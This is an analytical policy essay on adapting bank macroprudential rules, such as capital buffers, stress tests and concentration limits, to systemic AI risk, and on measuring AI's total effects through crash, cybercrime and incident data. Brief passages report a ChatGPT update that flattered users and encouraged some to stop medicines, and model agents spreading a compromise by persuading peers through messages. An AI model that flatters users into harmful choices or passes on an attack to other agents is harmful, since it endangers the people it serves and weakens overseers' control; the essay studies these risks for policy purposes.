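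Capital surcharges apply to banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. International regulators score the largest banks on their size, complexity, links to other institutions and cross-border business, and on how hard their services would be to replace. The highest-scoring banks must hold extra capital worth between 1 and 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Two banks that are equally likely to fail can face different requirements because one's failure would do more damage to the financial system.

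In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession or market crash and calculate whether banks would have enough capital to survive it. American regulators tested 19 large banks this way in 2009 and told ten of them to raise about 75 billion dollars in total. Testing every bank against the same scenario shows their combined shortfall, but a test that calculates each bank's losses separately can still miss a fire sale.

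The Bank of England tried to capture how financial firms' responses to a market shock affect one another in a system-wide exercise that ended in 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to a shock, then reconsidered after learning how the others' responses would affect them. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which regulators could have missed if they had reviewed each firm's plan separately.

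These tools set requirements for individual banks and adjust them to the state of the financial system or to a bank's importance within it. None of them limits total lending or the probability of a crisis, so they are not aggregate targets in the full sense, though they depend on someone measuring the aggregate.

### How well the tools work

Some of the best evidence comes from Spain, which from 2000 made banks set aside reserves in good years against losses in bad ones. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) compared banks that the rule affected more with banks it affected less. They found that after the financial crisis began, a reserve buffer 1 percentage point larger increased lending to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

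The Spanish rule did much less to restrain the boom, because firms that could borrow less from one bank went to another. The reserves were also too small for the crash that followed. Spain drew about 41 billion euros of European rescue money for its banks in 2012 and 2013.

*The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) covers 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Credit grew more slowly where governments used more macroprudential tools, but the link was weaker in countries with open and highly developed financial systems, where borrowers seem to have turned to foreign lenders. This is a bad sign for national AI rules, since a company can switch to a model hosted abroad more easily than it can borrow from a foreign bank.

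Banks may also refuse to use a buffer when they need it. Couaillier and colleagues (2022) found in *Caution: Do Not Cross!* that euro area banks with little capital above their required buffers lent less than other banks during the pandemic, although regulators had intended the buffers to be used at such times. The Bank of England avoided part of this problem in March 2020 by cutting its countercyclical buffer from 1 percent to zero, so banks could lend more without falling below a requirement.

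These results concern lending and employment. Financial crises are too rare for anyone to show convincingly that macroprudential rules have made them less frequent. The case that the rules soften a crisis is therefore good, the case that they restrain a boom is weaker, and the case that they prevent crises is mostly theoretical.

### Why adding systems does not dilute a common exposure

Banks spread their risks by lending to many borrowers, and a country might hope to do the same by using many AI systems. This works only as far as the systems fail independently. Suppose there are *N* systems, the harm each causes in a year has variance σ², and the harms from any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average harm combines *N* variances with *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

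(*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²) / *N*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change, so if ρ is positive, the variance cannot fall below ρσ². The table sets σ² to 1.

| Number of systems | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

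At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 systems to 10,000 barely reduces the variance. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 cuts it by nearly two-thirds. Buying from different suppliers may not lower the correlation that far, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

The formula measures how much harm varies from year to year but not its average. If everyone adopted the safest model available, average harm could fall while the worst years became more extreme. A regulator has to decide how much extra harm to accept in ordinary years to avoid a year in which all the systems fail together.

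### Fleets of agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for a fleet of AI agents built on one foundation model, another name for a general-purpose model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write in their own names and describe the paper as preliminary. They write the harm from agent *k* in one episode, meaning one bounded task or session, as

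*L* = *a* × *M* × *B* + ξ

where *B* is 1 if the shared model fails and 0 if it doesn't, *M* is the harm such a failure causes, *a* is how exposed this agent is, and ξ is the harm from the agent's own mistakes. They assume that exposure averages 1 across the fleet. They also assume that the agents' own mistakes follow the same distribution, with a finite variance, and are independent of one another and of the shared failure.

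They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

*M* × *p* / (1 − τ) + μ

where *p* is the chance of a shared failure, μ is the average harm from an agent's own mistakes, and τ is 0.95 if the regulator looks at the worst 5 percent. The formula requires *p* to be no more than 1 − τ, which is 5 percent here.

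In their illustration, *M* is 1, *p* is 3 percent and μ is 0.15, so the average harm over all episodes is 0.18. In 100 typical episodes, the shared model fails in three, with harm of 1.15 each, and the rest have harm of 0.15 each. The worst five are the three failures and two ordinary episodes, and their average harm is 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, and using a million agents would not lower the figure. Without the shared failure, it would drop towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

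Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers to show how the formula behaves, and nobody has estimated them for a real fleet. The theorem shows that adding agents won't help if a shared failure can happen, but not how likely one is. The model also assumes that the exposed agents fail in the same episode. A real flaw might surface only in certain tasks and over several weeks, which would give the developer time to fix it.

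With the same numbers, if two models with independent failures each ran half the agents, the expected shortfall would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten such models it would fall to about 0.32, but small failures would become more common, since the chance of at least one model failing would rise from 3 to 26 percent. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one foundation model before problems occur, which makes sense if society can absorb small failures but not large ones.

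But using different models may not be enough if the agents copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee let each agent add a share λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the whole result by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

They then remove the shared model and assume that agents copy one another more under stress, with λ rising from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in the worst 3 percent of episodes. Expected shortfall is then 0.29 and average harm is 0.17, even though every agent could be running a different model. Splitting the fleet into more groups that face independent conditions slowly narrows the gap between the two, from 0.12 with one group to about 0.02 with 16. But groups that trade in the same market wouldn't face independent conditions.

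Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption about stress a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a trading game that finance professionals had played before. The models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals, so they copied the crowd less. However, models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A company's instructions to its agents could therefore create a common exposure that a test of the underlying model wouldn't reveal.

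Agents can also spread an attack. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average through shared passwords and software, the attack dies out. If each also persuades 0.4 others by sending them convincing messages, the total is 1.2, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. An auditor who checked only the technical connections would have passed the fleet. Adding the two rates is correct only if an agent persuaded by a message spreads the attack both ways. If it can only pass on messages, this attack would still die out.

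### Basel-style buffers for AI laboratories

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into AI rules is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, by Mehta (2026) of MATS Research in Berkeley. It covers models that AI laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. Mehta starts with these models because laboratories often use their most capable models before releasing them, while most legal duties begin at release. A second phase would extend the system to released products.

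The main measure is effective compute-at-risk, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective amount of computation used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the sector. *R* is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools, so its autonomy score is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to software that production systems depend on, so its reach score is 0.15. Multiplying the operations by both scores gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The result is 6.4 × 10^25, above the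 illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. With fuller disclosure, the agent could have ended up in a lower tier.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight given to hours from testers who lack independence or full access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as only 588, short of the 1,000 required for the strictest tier. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The laboratory would have to cut the agent's access to the production software, stop adding users and tools, and pay for independent tests.

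Up to this point the proposal regulates one model at a time, and Mehta computes all three measures per model. The macroprudential part adds up these measures and compares laboratories. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the total ECAR of the most important laboratories is growing, how quickly scores on tests of AI agents are rising, and whether models have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When the index rises, a public coordinator would consider stricter requirements for everyone, much as a central bank considers the credit-to-GDP gap. Laboratories whose failure would damage the wider AI sector would become "systemically important AI institutions" and face stricter rules, as the largest banks do.

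Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the sector, so the index misses growth that all laboratories share, which a surge index ought to detect. Suppose three laboratories have models with autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and over a year all three models become twice as autonomous. Their scores stay the same, and so does their total ECAR. Mehta regards it as an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, and it does help in comparing laboratories. The test scores and capability thresholds might detect the shared growth, though Mehta gives no rule for combining them with ECAR.

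Adding up ECAR also ignores correlation. Two models at 3 × 10^25 each add up to 6 × 10^25 whether or not they share a hidden flaw. Mehta deals with this separately. The coordinator would track shared data, cloud providers and software, and look for warning signs such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two laboratories. These checks are sensible, but the proposal has no formula for turning their findings into stricter requirements.

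Like the bank rules it is based on, the system sets no maximum for the sector. It would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two American agencies that Mehta would put in charge has the power to demand reports or enforce the rules. Since it covers only internal use, it would not deal with trading agents, hiring software or most of the other products whose combined effects are the reason for setting aggregate targets.

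### An index of AI monoculture

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a measure for AI that financial firms already use. Their AI Monoculture Index multiplies three numbers:

*AMI* = φ × ρ × β

φ is the share of institutions that trade with AI, ρ is the correlation between the AI systems' signals, and β is the strength of feedback. Feedback arises because AI predictions move prices and developers then train new systems on those prices. Meng and Chen estimate the three numbers at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12.

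To estimate losses from the index, Meng and Chen divide it by a measure of how strongly trades move prices. They estimate that the result, *r*, lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Losses in a crash are then 1/(1 − *r*) times as large as they would otherwise be, or 18 to 54 percent larger. Meng and Chen compare this increase with the countercyclical buffer's range of 0 to 2.5 percent, but the buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, not of its losses. If a crash would otherwise cost a bank 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the extra loss would be between 0.7 and 2.2 percent of them. The upper figure would use up most of a full buffer.

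The estimates are less well supported than the formula. Meng and Chen used 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024 and found that portfolios became about 12 percent more similar after 2016. They infer the share of institutions using AI from this increase in similarity, but AI adoption is also supposed to explain the increase. The reports are quarterly, so they can't show whether AI systems rush to sell within the same hour. Meng and Chen acknowledge this limit and say that feedback is the quantity they can identify least directly.

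Multiplying the three numbers also makes the index unsuitable for many other uses of AI. If there is no feedback, the index is zero however similar the systems are. This is reasonable in Meng and Chen's market model, where similar signals alone make prices more volatile but don't multiply the losses. But hiring tools that all reject the same applicants would score zero if nobody trained them on one another's decisions. Nagaraj and Lee's fleet would also score zero, because one shared fault causes the damage without any feedback.

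Meng and Chen suggest stress tests in which many AI systems receive the same misleading signal and higher capital requirements for firms whose models are highly correlated. They also tentatively propose a maximum correlation of 0.5 for the most important institutions, which is below their estimate of 0.60 for AI users in general. A bank can't meet such a limit alone, because its correlation with other banks changes whenever those banks change their models.

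In the simulations, a rule requiring more varied models helped only modestly. A limit on how heavily traders rely on AI worked better, reducing volatility by 26 percent. Slowing down trading made matters worse, because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slower ones could not replace them. Real markets might respond differently, but the result suggests that restrictions do not always make a system safer.

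### Harm without an equivalent of capital

The bank rules work largely through capital, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar exists for harm from AI agents. They give three reasons. First, bank losses are all in money, whereas an agent might leak medical records, send a payment to the wrong account and break a law in one session, and there is no agreed way to measure all three harms in the same unit. Second, a euro of capital covers a euro of loss wherever it arises, but safeguards are not interchangeable. A team of human reviewers, for example, can't do the work of a system that reverses payments. Third, money can replace lost money, but some harms from agents, such as the leak of a secret file, can't be undone.

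The first reason is the weakest, because governments often put prices on harms that have no market, and Anterola and colleagues show that this can be done for AI by estimating its harms in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee correctly reply that a fixed exchange rate hides a value judgment inside a constant, but people can at least criticize the constant if it is published.

Their point about irreversible harm is much stronger, although money would still have some use. A developer that had to set aside a billion dollars for victims would have a reason to be careful, and the victims would receive some compensation. For some failures, spare capacity would be closer to bank capital than money would. A hospital with enough trained staff to read urgent scans without software can survive an outage at its supplier, much as a bank with enough capital can survive bad loans. Neither kind of reserve would help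 against a pathogen that someone had already released.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention reduces irreversible harm. In their model, a regulator can remove an agent's ability to take the dangerous action or reduce the share of agents exposed to the common fault. Monitoring has no effect because they assume that review comes too late to stop the action. But if a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, a reviewer has time to cancel it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to build in such delays, and it doesn't show that human review is useless.

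Mehta lists further differences between banks and AI laboratories. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check its capital, but no similar rule exists for a model's capability. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk through the price of its shares and debt, but there is no comparable price for the risk from a laboratory. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit booms build over years. Regulators usually give banks up to a year to meet a higher countercyclical buffer, and a laboratory could replace its best model more than once in that time. When buffers fail, a central bank can lend to the whole financial system, but nobody can do anything similar once a misaligned AI system has spread.

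Mehta also considers the objection that the proposal's ratios and tiers would make it look rigorous and give false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal copies what the bank rules do but not their form, and that its measures are a starting point for pilot exercises that could prove them wrong. This is a good defence of collecting the data, but a weaker one of using the measures to restrict a laboratory, as the worked example does, before anyone has shown that a higher ECAR goes with more harm.

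The countercyclical buffer also differs from Mehta's requirements in its purpose. A central bank releases the buffer in a crisis so that banks keep lending. Mehta's requirements would relax when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. But a laboratory can't draw on past safety tests in an emergency the way a bank draws on capital. Only the tightening during a boom carries over to AI, and tightening has a weaker record in banking than release does.

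Other macroprudential tools could be applied to AI without an equivalent of bank capital. Circuit breakers stop trading when a price moves too far, and a regulator could require a way to pause all agents of one type. In a stress test, the regulator could simulate the loss of a widely used model for a day and ask hospitals, banks and utilities how they would cope. Limits on concentration address common exposure most directly. Bank rules, for example, generally stop a bank from putting more than 25 percent of its core capital at risk with one borrower.

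A concentration limit for AI would have to apply to the whole system. Suppose each bank may use one model for at most half of its payments. If every bank splits its payments between the same two models, they all comply, but a fault in either model still stops half of the country's payments. A limit on each model's share of the country's payments would prevent this, but someone would have to add up the shares and tell some banks to switch. If the third-best model makes many more mistakes than the best, the limit could also do more harm in ordinary years than it prevents in bad ones.

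### What financial authorities have done

By late 2026, financial authorities had studied AI much more than they had regulated it. Cecchetti and colleagues assessed whether eleven features of current AI, such as speed and opacity, contribute to five sources of systemic risk. They found that difficulty in monitoring AI contributes to all five, while the similarity of models and the concentration of suppliers each contribute to four. They think existing macroprudential tools are probably sufficient if regulators recalibrate them, for instance by adjusting capital and liquidity requirements and using circuit breakers more widely.

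That judgment dates from autumn 2025. The report makes an exception for concentrated suppliers, similar models and more cyber-attacks, which it says may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. The first two are the common exposures that make the analogy with banking attractive. The report also notes that the EU's macroprudential authorities can't regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

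A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, partly fills this gap. In November 2025, European supervisors used it to designate 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes, but the law does not limit how many banks may depend on the same supplier.

In its November 2026 assessment, Britain's Financial Policy Committee warned that many AI agents responding to similar information or interacting across institutions could make markets more volatile and cash harder to obtain, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms about their use of AI four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial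 services* (2026). Such surveys are a first step towards measuring common exposure, provided they record which models firms use and for what.

The Bank is also concerned about how AI is financed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimated large technology companies would issue more than 305 billion dollars of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Existing bank rules suit this risk much better than they suit faulty agents, because the risk is that borrowers might not repay ordinary debts.

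The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other countries, can recommend rules but can't impose them. Its 2024 report on AI listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main vulnerabilities, and in 2025 the Board published indicators authorities could use to monitor them. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks from the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

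A financial regulator can order a bank to hold more capital or to stop using a model, but the bank may not know what is wrong with the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and that customers often don't know the weaknesses. They want regulation to reach the whole supply chain, because checking a bank's conduct afterwards does little to control agents that act on their own.

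## Whether the total effect of AI can be measured

A limit on AI's total effect depends on somebody being able to measure that effect. But people harmed by AI often don't know that an AI system was involved, and nobody collects all their cases in one place.

Measuring AI's total effect requires four things. Analysts must be able to count the effect, such as crashes, refused loans or stolen dollars. They must know the exposure, which is how much AI people are using and where. They must be able to estimate the baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. And the results must arrive while there is still time to act on them.

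The hardest part is usually estimating the baseline, meaning what would have happened without AI, because the effect of AI is often a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a country records 10,000 frauds in a year, give or take 100, and analysts estimate that there would have been 9,500 without AI, give or take 475. Their best estimate is that AI added 500 frauds, but if the two errors are independent, the margin of error is about 485, so AI may have added anywhere from almost none to nearly 1,000.

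Some aggregate targets don't need all four tests. Sweden counts everyone killed in road traffic, whatever caused the crash, so it needs no baseline to know whether it has met its target of at most 133 deaths. A limit on the number of qualified applicants whom every employer's software rejects could work in much the same way. A government does need to know exposure and a baseline when it wants to estimate how much of a change AI, or one particular company, has caused.

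### Driverless cars

AI's effect is easiest to measure for driverless cars, since crashes are visible and the cars record every mile. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By its own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over the distance Waymo drove, that amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. The analysis also found 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

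Waymo has an interest in this result, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with the American road safety agency, NHTSA, and Waymo publishes a list of the crashes it used. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and total mileage for passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for how often its own cars drive in the riskier parts of each city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the approximately 32 percent that people don't report to the police.

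Without this last adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The choice of location affects the result more. The estimated human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If human drivers everywhere crashed as rarely as they do in Phoenix, Waymo's cars would have avoided about 350 injury crashes instead of 841.

An independent check found much the same reduction in injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reviewed the 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of all kinds.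 The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

But independent evidence takes time. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 but covers only about 50 million driverless miles, less than a fifth of what Waymo had driven by then. The journal version of Waymo's own analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers only the first 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. Comparing deaths takes even longer because they are rare. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

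Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any company but Waymo, because operators must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service. The rate would be 5 crashes per million miles if those cars drove 10 million miles, but only 1 if they drove 50 million.

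A low crash rate doesn't prove that the total number of crashes has fallen. Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271 million miles, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, as many as human drivers would have in 48 million miles. So the fleet reduced the total if at least 18 percent of its miles replaced human driving, which seems very likely.

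Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. This keeps the comparison fair, because police data omit untouched vehicles too, but if a stopped robotaxi causes two other cars to collide, that crash belongs in the total. National statistics won't reveal such effects yet, because Waymo's driverless cars added only 0.02 percent to the roughly 222 billion miles that people drove in the places and years IIHS studied.

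### Overall road safety in British law

British law includes an aim for the total effect of self-driving vehicles on road safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), sets two aims for them. One is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The other is that these vehicles should make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be.

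The first aim is a standard that each vehicle can meet, while the second concerns everyone on the road and requires a baseline. This second aim guides how the government frames the principles without promising a result, and it isn't an aggregate target because it has no level or deadline. The official text still lists the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

The principles were in draft by June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a public consultation, proposes requiring no more than the standard of a careful and competent driver. The department argues that this already exceeds the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk, and that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. It also wants to match a planned UN regulation and worries that a stricter rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. Its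 evidence includes an earlier set of Waymo's figures, which it acknowledges might not hold for other companies or for Britain.

The UK government will have to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year, including how well it fits the safety principles. These assessments could become a useful measure, though not soon. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, from June 2025, set out a timetable for having the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

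Britain also has a true aggregate target for its roads. A strategy from January 2026 aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65 percent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Meeting the target wouldn't prove that self-driving vehicles had helped, since better roads or stricter policing could have caused the reduction. The vehicles could also improve safety in the Act's sense while injuries rose, if injuries would have risen more without them.

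One respondent to the department's earlier call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seem too cautious. Any resulting harm would count against the Act's second aim. But it might not appear in the vehicles' own safety record, so anyone assessing the fleet each year would have to look for it elsewhere.

### Cybercrime losses

Cybercrime is much harder to measure. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about 500 billion dollars a year for worldwide losses. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who give a 90 percent interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates. They also scaled up a survey of British businesses and one of American individuals to the whole world, and combined these with global spending on cybersecurity, which they used as a proxy for the cost of defence.

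Reported losses are far smaller. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. This figure mainly covers one country and includes only victims who complained, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

If AI raised worldwide losses from 500 billion dollars a year to 550 billion, both totals would lie well inside the interval, as would 450 billion if AI had lowered losses by the same amount. An analyst with estimates this rough couldn't tell whether AI had raised losses, lowered them or made no difference. Even the 67.9 billion dollars that Anterola and colleagues expect a single powerful model to add would be too small to detect.

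The definition of a loss also causes problems. The 500 billion dollar total includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. If companies spent 50 billion dollars more on security and criminals stole 40 billion less as a result, the total would rise by 10 billion. That increase is a real cost to society, but a government would be wrong to read it as a rise in crime.

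### An index of change

A government can reply that it only needs to know whether losses are rising. If it uses the same flawed method every year, many of the errors cancel out when it compares years. A survey that captures a fifth of all losses would record 500 billion dollars as 100 billion, and 550 billion as 110 billion. Both figures would be far too low, but they would still correctly show a rise of 10 percent.

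This is a good reply if the survey is precise enough. If random error typically moves each year's result by 3 percent, the margin of error on the change is about 8 percentage points, so a rise of 10 percent can be detected. If random error is 5 percent, the margin is about 14 points, and the same rise can't be distinguished from random error.

The survey must also keep capturing the same share of losses, and AI could change that share. If chatbots made it easier to file a complaint and the share rose from 20 to 22 percent, the index would go up by 10 percent without any extra crime. More convincing frauds could lower the share, because some victims would never discover that they had been defrauded.

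An index also doesn't measure change in dollars. A 10 percent rise means 10 billion dollars if the true level is 100 billion, and 100 billion if it is 1 trillion. A government could therefore use an index for a target such as cutting losses by a quarter, but not for a risk budget, which requires adding up developers' expected harm in dollars.

An index of losses is not enough to determine how much AI contributed to them, because losses also depend on how many people shop online and how well police forces cooperate, and because defenders use AI too. The index could stay flat because AI added $50 billion in losses while better security prevented the same amount.

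Investigators could take a random sample of crimes and record whether the criminals used AI. If they used it in 40 percent of cases, and a quarter of those crimes wouldn't have happened without it, AI caused 10 percent of the crimes. Computer forensics might show how often criminals used AI, but investigators would have to judge what those criminals would have done without it, and evidence from the crime itself can't settle that.

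Comparing groups can help measure AI's effect. Suppose email fraud rose by 30 percent in countries whose languages few foreign criminals speak, but by 12 percent in English-speaking countries. The 18-point gap would be evidence that AI translation had increased fraud, if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The comparison would not show any effect that AI had on both groups equally.

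Comparing outcomes with and without AI gets harder as AI spreads. Waymo can compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers because people still drive most cars on the same streets. Once nearly every criminal uses AI, there will be no similar group without it, so a government that wants a baseline should start collecting data early.

### What the available instruments count

Incident databases are the best-known way of tracking harm from AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including a website that accepts submissions from the public and an OECD monitor that scans news headlines around the world. Most entries are news events involving an AI system. One records that police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that was banned there. The databases are good at showing what kinds of harm occur,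 but a count of entries largely measures news coverage. Newspapers might report that faulty software refused someone a loan when it first happens, but they won't report thousands of similar cases.

Dai and colleagues would instead let people report their bad experiences with a particular system to an organisation that looks for patterns. American health authorities already do this for vaccines. If reports of a side effect arrive more often than expected, as happened with heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, the authorities investigate. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

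Informal reports have worked quickly in at least one case. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in some conversations it encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was easy to turn into a funny or shocking post. Reports of a dull fault that affects only a few people are much less likely to spread.

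Pooled reports still don't give a total. A thousand reports could represent 2,000 cases or 100,000, depending on how many people report. Job applicants often can't report anything, because they see the rejection but not the software behind it. Each reporting scheme also covers only one system, so someone would have to combine reports from several schemes to find people whom more than one system had failed.

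Laboratories can study how people use their models without waiting for complaints. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups similar conversations with Claude and has Claude label each group. This can show how many people ask for medical advice and reveal uses that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't show whether the advice helped or harmed them. Clio also covers only one company's model, and no laboratory's records include people who run downloaded models at home.

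Outsiders have weaker evidence. In another study, Dai and colleagues found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a ChatGPT forum increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They think an observer could have spotted this almost as it happened. But without usage data from OpenAI, they couldn't say how common such use was or whether the new model caused the increase.

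Companies are unlikely to fill this gap voluntarily. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Interviews with developers suggested that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

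Even perfect reports of this type would leave out most of the total effect. Reuel and colleagues studied only properties of the models and excluded effects on inequality, trust and the labour market, because these depend on how people use the models.

A count of deployed AI agents would help measure exposure. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want every bank that uses agents for important work to keep a register of each agent's owner, purpose and underlying model, and a map of which agents share models, data or tools. A regulator that combined these registers could work out how much of a country's lending depends on one model, which it would need to know to apply a limit on common exposure.

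The number of agents is a poor measure of AI activity. A program might start 1,000 agents and delete them after a minute, for a total of about 17 hours of work, while a single agent running all year would work 8,760 hours. Hours or actions would be better units, but neither measures how much harm the agents do. A count based on registration would also miss agents run by criminals, who wouldn't register them.

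Public documents can reveal AI use that organisations don't disclose. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to infer that the new hydrogen bomb contained lithium, and Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. They ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, all connected to government or the Chinese Communist Party, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged almost no text from 2021, but in text from early 2026 it flagged an average of 7 percent in the Chinese sources and 5 percent in the American ones. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

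The intervals around those averages run from 2 to 12 percent and from 1 to 11 percent, so the study doesn't show that either government uses AI more than the other. Some samples were also tiny, such as the five documents from the White House science office in 2026, which showed no sign of AI writing. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors can be fooled and that few independent tests exist for Chinese. Pangram's maker paid for part of the work. The method is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it every month, and it has a baseline from before AI writing became common. It detects exposure to AI but can't show whether a ministry that drafts with AI makes worse decisions.

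### Comparing decisions with expectations

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a monitor that looks for changes in the decisions themselves. A bank lists the possible outcomes, states how often it expects each one, and compares this with what its agents actually do. The result is

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of proportions are. *M*₂ is 1 when the observed and expected proportions are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common.

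Suppose a bank expects its agents to approve 60 percent of applications, refuse 30 percent and send 10 percent to a person, but they actually approve 50 percent, refuse 30 percent and send 20 percent to a person. *M*₂ is then about 0.98. The bank has to decide beforehand how far *M*₂ may fall before someone investigates.

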